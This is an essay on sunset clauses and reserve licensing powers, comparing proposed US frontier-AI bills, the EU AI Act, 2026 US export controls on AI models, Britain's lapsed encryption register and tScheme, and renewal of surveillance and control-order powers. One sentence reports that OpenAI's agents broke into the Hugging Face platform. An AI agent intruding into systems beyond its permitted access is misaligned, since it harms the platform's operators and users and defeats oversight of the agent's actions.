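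Every such order would expire. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one ran out. A final order would lapse after 90 days, so the two together could last no more than 135 days without a renewal. The Secretary could renew for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but would have to make a new finding each time based on the facts at that point.

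The power to issue these orders is permanent, although each order is temporary. Congress would receive notice of an order or renewal within three days but would not vote on it. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. If the Secretary did nothing, the developer could resume work. Under a licensing law, by contrast, the developer would have to wait for permission, so official delay would keep the model off the market.

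### Other proposals, and Europe's permanent law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to model licensing than either House text. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system, again one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The developer would have to submit to the tests and hand over information, but would not have to pass. As introduced, the bill appears to have ended the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If so, it has a much longer period before expiry than the June draft.

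Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a weaker proposal. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

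The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 with no expiry date. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model after its release. A review clause requires the Commission to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

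The European law does put a time limit on one power. It gave the Commission five years to amend certain technical details by itself, including the computing threshold for the most powerful models. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before the end. Opponents therefore have to organise a vote to stop it, whereas the power under the British clause of 2000 ended if nobody acted.

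Britain has moved more slowly. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

### Where the American bills stand

The FRONTIER Act had supporters in both parties but little time. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

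The delay came despite interest in Congress. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found members more willing to regulate AI development but doubted that they would do it quickly. The same day, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan announced an appeal to House leaders in a press release, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recorded in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

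Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). New sponsors could restore the three-year dates using wording from the June draft.

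### Licensing without a licensing law

Congress has not created a licence for frontier models, but in summer 2026 the executive branch began to influence which models the public could use. The fullest critical account is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party.

In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for frontier developers. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners, but these ended all public access to both models.

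Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for a limited start. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

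The Center argues that these steps together create a licensing regime, though none does so alone. Officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Because the criteria are secret, a president could favour a company he likes or demand changes to a model's output about politics. In the Center's example, a White House gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The Center does not claim that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

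The government rejects the licensing label. The June order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House kept to a voluntary programme through September and October, and AI executives signed an accord with the president on 29 September. In the government's view, companies that delay a release at its request do so by choice.

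On a narrow reading, the June order and the export controls are compatible. The order limits only what its own section authorises, and the Commerce Department used a different power ten days later. But the Center calls the two a stark contradiction, and a developer who took the order as a promise that nobody would need permission had good reason to feel misled.

Whether the arrangement amounts to licensing depends largely on what would have happened to a company that refused. No published rule prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone, but officials made their request soon after taking a competitor's models off the market, so it is reasonable to infer that OpenAI did not feel free to ignore it. The evidence for a settled system is weaker, since it comes from two companies within about a month. The practice is harsher than a licensing law in one way, because an applicant for a licence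 can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

### When the executive's powers would end

Powers of this kind tend not to have expiry dates. An executive order normally stays in force until a president revokes it. The main statute on export controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no end date either. If the June directive rested on that Act and set no date of its own, the controls would last until officials chose to lift them. The voluntary framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it has a time limit. The most effective restraint on releasing a model in 2026 may therefore also have the weakest arrangements for ending it.

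The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace these improvised controls with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It mentions two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency section would provide much of this, but not the override. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through that section, and a restriction imposed on that ground by any other route would be unenforceable. Restrictions on other grounds would not be limited in this way. A future administration could justify export controls as a way to keep a technology from a foreign rival, and the Act's time limits might then not apply.

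| Instrument | What is licensed | Expiry date | Method of renewal | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Auditors | Three years after enactment for the Center, transparency, audits and preemption | A new Act of Congress | Federal duties end and states may regulate model development again |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Auditors; large developers must also register each year | None | None needed | Federal duties and preemption continue |
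| Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | Nothing; an order stops or restricts a model | 45 days at most for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | A new written finding by the Secretary, for final orders only | The developer may resume |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Nothing formally; deployment depends on taking part in federal tests | Apparently seven years | A new Act of Congress | The testing programme ends |
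| EU AI Act | No licence for general-purpose models | None for the Act; five years for the Commission's power to amend details | Automatic, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The Act and the power both continue |
| US export controls and release requests, summer 2026 | In effect, the release of some models | None in the main export statute | None needed under that statute | Controls stay until officials lift them, unless the directive set a date |

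## A licensing power held in reserve while industry regulates itself

In September 2026 six American technology companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors and tighten their internal controls on AI. No licensing law is ready to take effect if they break that promise. Britain had such a law for encryption. Parliament enacted Part I of the Electronic Communications Act as a reserve power, which ministers would bring into force only if self-regulation failed. The industry had until May 2005 to show that the power was unnecessary.

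Governments hold a licensing power in reserve in the hope that companies will regulate themselves better if a minister can step in. In Britain, the threat of intervention probably helped create an industry scheme, but it can't explain why the scheme was still running twenty years later.

### The bargain

Patricia Hewitt set out the terms at the Bill's second reading in November 1999. According to Hansard, she called the approach "co-regulation", in which the government decides the objectives and industry finds a way to meet them. The Alliance for Electronic Business, an industry group, was drawing up an approvals scheme, with BT, IBM and Royal Mail involved. Ministers would leave Part I unused after royal assent. In 2004 they would hold an "open review" of self-regulation and let the power lapse if it was working well.

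In July the DTI had called the choice between a statutory scheme and an industry one "finely balanced" and promised to consult on it once the Bill had passed. By November Hewitt had more or less chosen the industry scheme, although it was not yet running.

Alan Duncan, for the Conservatives, asked by what criteria she would judge that a voluntary regime had succeeded or failed. She referred him to a list that the DTI had published in July. A good scheme, whether public or private, would:

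- cover a broad range of services, including both signatures and confidentiality;
- be rigorous, impartial and trusted across the industry, without keeping out new firms;
- take account of consumers' views;
- set technical and procedural standards, which the government could monitor and influence if the scheme was private;
- enforce those standards through assessment, sanctions, redress for consumers and a public list of members;
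- take account of the draft EU directive on electronic signatures, so that British providers could show that they met it.

This is a sensible description of a well-designed scheme, but it only partly answers Duncan. The list has no minimum number of approved firms and no measure of whether customers trusted them more, so a scheme with excellent rules and very few members could have met most of it. Hewitt did not say how far short a scheme would have to fall before she acted, and she named no one but the government to judge this. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, ministers would not bring Part I into force if the government "continues to be satisfied" with the industry scheme.

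Nick St Aubyn, another Conservative, suggested that ministers drop Part I and, if self-regulation failed, return with a fresh Bill and the evidence to justify it. Hewitt replied that the Opposition was complaining about delay while telling her to find parliamentary time for a second Bill, and she called her own approach "much more sensible".

She had a point about time, since Labour had taken two and a half years to introduce the first Bill. But the advantage of a reserve power shrank in February 2000, when the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, agreed in the House of Lords to table amendments that would require a vote in both Houses before Part I could start (Hansard, 2000). Ministers would still avoid having to pass a new Act, but they would have to persuade Parliament that self-regulation had failed.

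Sainsbury's better argument was that nobody could yet judge the industry scheme, because it had not begun. He thought it "thoroughly irresponsible" to give up the statutory option at that stage. Baroness Buscombe, for the Conservatives, trusted the industry to set its own standards and wanted the five-year period shortened significantly.

Ministers' description of the bargain also differed from the law they were passing. They said the power would lapse if the industry scheme worked well, but under the five-year clause it would lapse if ministers did nothing, whether the scheme had succeeded or failed. The clause did not mention a review either. In a debate on 14 March 2000, also in Hansard, one speaker argued that the government should review the legislation continually because the technology was changing so fast, but the 2004 review remained only a promise. Hewitt was well placed to keep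 that promise, as she became Trade and Industry Secretary in 2001 and still held the post in 2004.

### tScheme by 2004

The industry's scheme, tScheme, became a company on 19 May 2000, six days before the Act received royal assent, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for TSCHEME LIMITED (04000985)*. Its founders aimed to make government regulation unnecessary, according to The Register's April 2004 news report *Digital certificate regime wins UK gov plaudits*. *Assurance for electronic transactions*, a page from LRQA, one of the firms that carry out the assessments, lists becoming the "preferred option for fulfilling Part I" among tScheme's objectives.

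Approval is fairly demanding. UKAS's *CIS 3 Certification of Trust Service Providers seeking approval under tScheme* (2024), guidance from the national body that accredits certifiers, describes the current procedure. A provider writes a specification of the service it wants approved. An accredited assessor checks the paperwork, then examines whether the provider's security controls are adequate and whether it delivers the service as described. The assessor also looks for overstated claims and for unfavourable terms that customers might miss. The person who decides on certification can't have taken part in the audit. tScheme then signs a contract that lets the provider use its mark. Assessors normally return at least once a year and repeat the full process at least every three years.

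Few companies had tScheme approval by the time the government was due to judge the scheme. In answer to a question from the Earl of Northesk in the Lords, Hansard (2002) lists three by the end of October 2002: the Royal Bank of Scotland, BT Ignite and a firm recorded as "Trutis". The government said it was looking for ways to increase take-up.

Northesk also asked how the government measured the scheme's success and whether the scheme was succeeding by that measure. Lord Macdonald, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the Act set out the objectives of a statutory scheme and that the Trade and Industry Secretary would decide whether to use the power. He did not say how success was measured or whether the scheme was succeeding, and ministers still had no better answer to Duncan's question three years after it was asked.

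In April 2004 Stephen Timms, the minister for e-commerce, said tScheme had shown a flexibility "almost impossible to achieve through a traditional regulatory model". He spoke at a presentation where KPMG and Lloyd's Register received certificates as approved assessors. Several services received approval, including one from BT for managing digital certificates, though The Register gave no total. tScheme's members included Microsoft, IBM, Vodafone, Barclays, Royal Mail and the Confederation of British Industry.

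Of the six criteria, tScheme probably did best on standards and enforcement. It was weaker on consumers. The Register described tScheme's work so far as mainly for trade between businesses and named no consumer group among its members, though the list may have been incomplete. Impartiality is harder to judge, because BT and the Royal Bank of Scotland part-owned the body that approved their services, but outside firms assessed them. The scheme may also have been too narrow. The profiles described in UKAS's 2024 guidance deal with digital credentials and proof of identity, whereas the DTI had also wanted a scheme to cover services that keep messages secret.

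Whether self-regulation succeeded depends on why tScheme had so few members. Demand for digital certificates may have been low, in which case an official register would have had few members too. Timms had no statutory scheme to compare with tScheme, so his praise rested on an assumption about how a public regulator would have performed.

### The missing review

No readily available record shows that the government held its open review in 2004 or published one. Neither FIPR's press release nor Out-Law News's report on the day Part I lapsed mentioned a review. Departmental papers may record a private review, but that would not have kept Hewitt's promise of an open one, which would have let critics such as Northesk test the evidence.

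Timms's speech is the nearest public equivalent to an inquiry. It came in the right year and gave a judgement, but it is a poor substitute because he was a minister praising the scheme at its own presentation, whereas an inquiry might have found against it.

### What happened after the deadline

tScheme outlived the threat. Companies House still listed the company as active in early 2025, and its approvals have appeared on the government's own Digital Marketplace, a catalogue for public-sector buyers, at £4,400 to £20,500 a year. For a time it also did official work. As Open Identity Exchange, a membership body for the digital identity industry, describes, tScheme managed the national list of trust service providers for the government. According to the ICO's *Using the UK Trusted List*, the Information Commissioner's Office, which is Britain's data protection regulator, took over that list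 on 1 October 2022.

By then Britain had a statutory approval system after all, under a 2014 EU regulation known as eIDAS, which it kept in amended form after leaving the EU. The UK government's *Adoption of trust services call for views* explains that providers need "qualified" status from the ICO to offer qualified trust services, such as the most secure kind of electronic signature. The ICO can also audit providers and revoke the status. The government's response to the consultation, *Adoption of trust services*, describes the framework as little changed since 2016.

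This is close to what Part I would have created, at least for signatures, an official mark that providers of ordinary services do not need. The state therefore did eventually become involved in this field, even though Part I lapsed in 2005. tScheme adapted to the new law, and providers can use its audits as evidence when they apply for qualified status.

### Why a reserve power might discipline an industry

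Ofcom, the British communications regulator, prefers to work with industry where it can, but has warned that without statutory regulation companies may sometimes have too little incentive to regulate themselves well. A reserve power is meant to strengthen that incentive. A firm should behave well if it expects poor conduct to lead to a statutory scheme and would rather behave well than face that scheme.

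A reserve power is a credible threat only if ministers are willing to use it and firms would mind if they did. Part I was weak in both respects. Hewitt and Sainsbury had said repeatedly that they hoped never to use it. Even if they had used it, approval would still have been voluntary, and the industry would mainly have lost the money it had spent on tScheme and its control over the standards. That was apparently enough to make large companies set up a scheme, but it probably didn't worry BT's managers much. A reserve power to impose compulsory licences, like those planned in 1997, would have been a much stronger threat.

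Ministers also need to be able to see how the industry is performing. They could count tScheme's approvals and read its rules, but they could not easily tell whether it was making electronic commerce safer. They had also never said how many approvals would be enough. Without a definition of failure, firms can't tell which conduct would trigger the power, and ministers can always find a reason not to use it.

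Finally, ministers need the evidence while they can still act on it. The British plan was reasonable in this respect, since tScheme had approved its first companies by 2002 and a review in 2004 would have left at least some months for the votes in Parliament. Buscombe's shorter period might have ended before there was much to assess.

### Working backwards from the deadline

Even if all these conditions hold at the start, an expiry date weakens the threat over time. Suppose good conduct costs a firm £50,000 a year, and a statutory scheme would cost it £400,000 in total. If misconduct this year carries a 50% chance of bringing on the scheme, the expected penalty is £200,000 and the firm behaves. If the chance is only 10%, the expected penalty is £40,000 and misconduct is cheaper. In general the threat works while

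$$pL > c$$

where *p* is the chance that misconduct brings on the statutory scheme, *L* is what the scheme would cost the firm, and *c* is the cost of behaving well. On the day after the deadline *p* is zero, or nearly so.

In practice, the threat to start Part I ended weeks before the power lapsed on 25 May 2005. Ministers needed votes in both Houses to start it, and because of the general election on 5 May, neither House could vote between the dissolution of Parliament in April and its return in mid-May. A minister who wanted to write regulations and consult on them first would have had to begin much earlier.

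The minister can also reason backwards from the deadline. If she expects firms to relax as soon as the power lapses, she should start the statutory scheme just before then, however well they have behaved. Good behaviour would then earn firms only a delay, which shrinks as the deadline approaches. If she expects them to stop trying as a result, she should act a little sooner, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier date. This leads her either to start the scheme at once or, if she dislikes it too much ever to start it, to make a threat that firms ignore from the beginning. Either way, holding the power in reserve does not discipline firms during its five years.

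Real ministers and firms are less single-minded than this and know less about each other's intentions, so the practical worry is more modest. A review held before the deadline can only examine how firms behave under the threat of licensing, and good conduct then is weak evidence of how they will behave without it.

The law could let ministers extend the deadline if the evidence is unclear, which the 2000 Act did not. Firms would then have to behave well for longer, since they could not be sure when the threat of licensing would end. But a minister who could keep extending the power would never have to decide whether self-regulation had worked.

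Another answer is that Parliament can always pass a new law, so the threat never quite disappears. On the day of the repeal, the American journalist Declan McCullagh (2005), in *Are the encryption wars really over?*, warned that controls in the United States could return swiftly if terrorists used encryption to hide a plot that killed thousands. This is plausible, but it supports St Aubyn's argument as much as Hewitt's. If the prospect of a new law keeps companies honest, the reserve power adds only speed, and if it doesn't, companies have good reason to wait for the deadline.

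Firms may also behave well because their reputations depend on it. Those that sell trust need customers to believe in them, and an outside audit helps. This explanation fits tScheme's later history best, because the scheme continued for about two decades after the threat had gone, contrary to what the objection would predict. But this also weakens the case for reserve powers, because it suggests that by 2005 something other than Part I was keeping the scheme going.

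Reputation is a less reliable protection in frontier AI. A customer who buys an insecure electronic signature suffers the loss and can choose a better supplier next time. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. Developers care about public opinion, but their customers may value a model's speed or price more than precautions that mostly protect other people.

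### Developers' own frameworks

Frontier AI developers already publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities a company will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their first versions in 2023. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

A California law in force since January 2026 makes these promises partly enforceable. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. But each developer still decides most of what its framework requires, and a developer that fears breaking a strict promise can replace it with a weaker one. A reserve power would instead let the government substitute its own rules.

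### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord of 29 September 2026, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The four-point plan relies on the companies to regulate themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its contents as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

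Deadlines followed in early December, after officials from the president's AI task force met the signatories. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI (Elon Musk runs both). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also set January dates for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls. The standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

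The Accord's deadlines apply to companies, and the government loses nothing if they miss them, whereas the British government stood to lose a power if it did not act by its 2005 deadline. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise, but the Accord itself does not make that illegal.

Congress has not enacted a reserve power to enforce the Accord. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but a government considering regulation is much less of a threat than one that already has the power to regulate. The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory for very large developers, but the bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January. That is after the deadline for hiring auditors and before the deadline for the control standards. The Democratic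 majorities in the new Congress might be more willing to pass such a bill, so the threat of regulation could grow after the deadlines, unlike in Britain.

The administration does have one power that companies have reason to fear, the export controls it applied to two Anthropic models in June. But these controls are a seriously flawed way to enforce the Accord, because no published rule connects them to it. A company can't be confident that hiring a rigorous auditor will protect it from export controls, or that hiring a poor one will expose it to them. The threat may therefore make companies eager to please officials without making them more careful about safety.

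Anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by 31 December, but unless the audit reports are public, it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good and whether the company acts on the findings. Secrecy is already in dispute in a related programme, the voluntary framework for government review of frontier models under the June executive order. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies urged the president to publish that framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access.

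The companies will hire their own auditors, and there is no federal licence to show which auditors are competent. tScheme was stricter because its assessors needed accreditation from a national body that did not sell approvals.

It is also unclear who would declare that the Accord had failed. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board could be a better judge than a minister if its members were independent and had published criteria to apply. But Trump also negotiated the Accord and wants the companies to build data centres quickly, so he would have strong reasons to call the Accord a success. If the board is to do more than receive the companies' reports, someone will have to answer Duncan's question for it, preferably before the first audits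 come in.

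## Whether an expiry date forces a real decision on renewal

In 1999 Alan Duncan asked ministers how they would know whether self-regulation had failed. They still had not told him when the power they held in reserve lapsed in 2005. This poses a problem for the most popular argument for sunset clauses, that an expiry date forces people to decide.

The argument is much older than the name. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in *The Federalist*. He expected it to make legislators debate the army afresh every two years and vote "in the face of their constituents", as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). The opposition would also get a regular chance to warn the public. In its modern form, the argument has four premises:

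1. The date puts the power on the legislature's agenda.
2. By then, legislators have evidence that they lacked when they created the power.
3. People who want to keep the power have to justify it, because it ends if they lose.
4. Powers that nobody can justify therefore end.

The fourth is really a conclusion from the other three, but it can come true without them.

### A lapse that nobody had to decide on

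Parliament held no vote on the encryption register in 2005 because section 16 of the Act, as passed, let ministers end the register by doing nothing. The public record would have been the same whether ministers had studied the industry's scheme carefully or forgotten about the register. The open review promised for 2004 might have shown which had happened, but the clause did not require a review.

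The first premise therefore failed, but an unneeded power still ended. Anyone who wanted the register would have had to argue for it, and apparently nobody did. For a voluntary quality mark with no users, this outcome took little effort and was probably right. But a commencement deadline also removes powers that are needed but that nobody has got round to using. The register would have lapsed in the same way if the industry scheme had been failing badly and ministers had been too busy to act.

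An expiry clause usually works differently, because officials are already using the power when it is due to expire and will ask to keep it. The legislature then has to vote on renewal, and one can assess how well it made that decision.

### Yearly votes on control orders

Under the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, the British Home Secretary could impose control orders on terrorism suspects without a trial. These could confine a suspect to one address for much of the day. The powers expired after a year unless both Houses of Parliament agreed to renew them. Ministers asked for a renewal every year from 2006 to 2011, and Parliament approved each one.

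Parliament voted regularly on whether to keep control orders, but the Commons normally debates a renewal order for no more than 90 minutes, and MPs can only approve or reject it, not amend it. An independent reviewer reported each year on how ministers were using the powers, so lack of evidence was not the main problem. Parliament renewed the system even after the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, concluded in 2010 that it was no longer sustainable. Members who thought control orders were badly designed, but were afraid to have nothing in their place, could not vote for something better.

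Control orders ended because the government changed. The coalition that took office in May 2010 reviewed counterterrorism law and replaced control orders with the somewhat milder restrictions of the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011. The yearly debates may have kept attention on the subject and given critics material, but the new government itself sought the sixth renewal to keep control orders until their replacement was ready.

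The 2011 Act gave ministers five years between renewals instead of one, and the third renewal is due by 13 December 2026. Renewal can be quick. In 2021 ministers published a draft order on 2 November and signed the order on 7 December, six days before it took effect, according to the entry for The Stationery Office's *The Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021* (2021).

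Since 2011, Parliament has substantially changed ministers' powers to restrict suspects. In 2015 it let ministers move suspects to another part of the country, and in April 2021 it raised the maximum length of the restrictions from two years to five. Both changes came in ordinary Acts that ministers could have proposed at any time, while the renewals changed only the expiry date.

The renewal votes may have some value, because a minister who knows that both Houses will vote may use a power more carefully. This effect is hard to measure, since nobody can see the orders that a Home Secretary decided not to make. But the British Parliament has a poor record of reconsidering powers at renewal, and renewal by order seems to be a large part of the reason.

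### Renewal by a new Act

In the United States, Congress usually has to pass a new Act to renew an expiring power, so members can amend it. Expiring laws take up much of Congress's time. Gersen cites a finding that they significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs in 1992. An aide to one House committee complained that "we are not the masters of our own fates", giving the example of a nuclear industry law that was about to expire.

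Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. About half of its surveillance powers were set to expire at the end of 2005. As the date approached, members argued at length, passed a short extension because they could not agree, and renewed most of the powers in March 2006. Gersen uses this history to argue that Congress does not renew laws automatically, and that legislators sometimes examine an expiring law as intensely as a permanent one.

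But Congress also made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent, so opponents had one serious debate about them with no right to another. The first renewal can remove the expiry date for good, a weakness that supporters of expiry clauses rarely mention. Legislators could easily do the same with an AI law after three uneventful years.

Gersen's evidence on the second premise is mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, and later made it permanent for a time, despite extensive research showing that it had little or no effect on hiring. Yet Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm. His article is a legal analysis with selected examples, and he says he had no comprehensive study to rely on. The legal scholars John Ip and Emily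 Berman, who each published an article on counterterrorism sunsets in 2013, also worked from the histories of particular laws. Such histories can show why one renewal was thorough and another was not, but not how often either happens.

Secrecy makes the second premise especially doubtful for security powers. In May 2011 Congress extended three surveillance powers for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting one of them, but classification rules stopped him from explaining. Two years later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had been using that power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When it came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended this bulk collection.

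This is probably the best American example in favour of expiry dates. Without a date, the agencies' supporters could have blocked reform by refusing to hold a vote, but in 2015 they risked losing the power altogether. The evidence, though, came from Snowden's disclosures rather than the expiry date. If he had kept quiet, most members would have known about as little in the 2015 debate as they did in 2011.

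### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between those foreigners and people in the United States, and members of Congress have long disagreed over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for those messages.

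Congress created the Section 702 power in 2008 with an expiry date and kept renewing it, each time with a new date. One short extension in the annual defence bill moved the date to 19 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). A full renewal followed that month.

People still disagree about whether that renewal tightened or widened the power. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argues for keeping the power in *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026). He counts more than 50 reforms and notes that 147 House Democrats voted for them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, told Congress that the same Act let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of additional companies. The two claims are compatible, because a renewal that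 lets members amend a power also lets its supporters ask for more, which the British procedure does not allow.

The figures on searches are open to dispute too. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters can reasonably cite the fall, but the FBI had failed to record some of its searches, and Goitein (2026) warned that the true number might be much higher.

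In March 2026 the court that oversees this surveillance reportedly approved the programme for another year, but its order was secret, so the public debate lacked that evidence too. The chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate intelligence committee asked officials to publish the order within 15 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), officials had still not published it by 22 June, ten days after the power expired.

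The power still came close to renewal. It failed partly because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). A procedural vote in the Senate failed a week before the deadline, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The next day the power lapsed for the first time since 2008, although collection could continue until March 2027 under existing court approval.

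This appears to be what the forced-renewal argument predicts. The government had to win a vote, failed to persuade enough members, and lost the power. McKinney (2026) welcomed the result in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

I would not say that Congress had judged the power unjustified, however.

Many of the Democrats who withheld their votes in June had supported renewal two years earlier. The law had changed little since, but they had a new reason to worry about who would be using it. It is fair to consider whether the person in charge can be trusted before granting a secret power, but that is a separate question from whether the surveillance works.

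By November the same party's senior members on the intelligence committees were trying to restore the power before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do this through the defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to insist on reform. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real change. An expiry date fixes when a power ends, but supporters can still partly choose which legislators vote on renewal and what else is in the bill.

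### Who has to make the case

The third premise is the best supported of the four. Opponents of a permanent American law need majorities in both chambers, and usually the president's signature, to repeal it, but they can stop a renewal if just one chamber refuses. In the first Congress's debate over whether an import tax should expire, Elbridge Gerry, a member, argued that the president or a single chamber could block the tax's repeal if it had no end date.

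However, supporters of a law can win a renewal vote without justifying the law. Officials who want to keep a security power know far more about it than their critics do, and can warn that people will die if it ends. Private groups that benefit from an expiring law can lobby to renew it. Kysar (2011) is sceptical of temporary laws for similar reasons. In *Lasting Legislation*, she denies that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also raises concerns about their effect on political bargaining, including that a law that keeps expiring gives legislators regular chances to collect donations from the people who depend on it.

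Gersen is less worried because he expects an interest group to pay less for three years of a benefit than for a permanent one, so repeated renewals need not increase total spending on lobbying. But he accepts that lower prices may let smaller groups join in, which could make matters worse. Neither argument shows how much lobbying an AI law would attract. Kysar's objections are strongest for laws that Congress makes temporary to satisfy budget rules, and weaker for emergencies and experiments, which are closer to frontier AI.

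American states have tried to improve on an expiry date alone by adding a formal review. Legislative staff or state auditors typically examine a law or licensing board every four to twelve years and recommend whether to keep it, change it or let it expire, according to a study by the Mercatus Center (2015), a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation. The study concludes that legislatures value these reviews mainly as a way to bargain with agencies, which otherwise know more and have more power than the legislatures do.

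Texas has one of the most active sunset review systems. Its Sunset Advisory Commission is made up mostly of legislators, and its professional staff study each agency about once every twelve years. Since 1977, several hundred reviews have led Texas to close roughly 40 agencies and merge or transfer about 50 more. Most agencies survive with changes, and the legislature has adopted about four-fifths of the commission's recommendations since 2001.

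These results support a modest version of the forced-renewal argument, that an expiry date leads to reforms more often than to closure. They do not show how much the threat of closure adds, since good staff reports might have persuaded legislators to make the reforms anyway. The closures also include small or inactive bodies that few people would have fought to keep.

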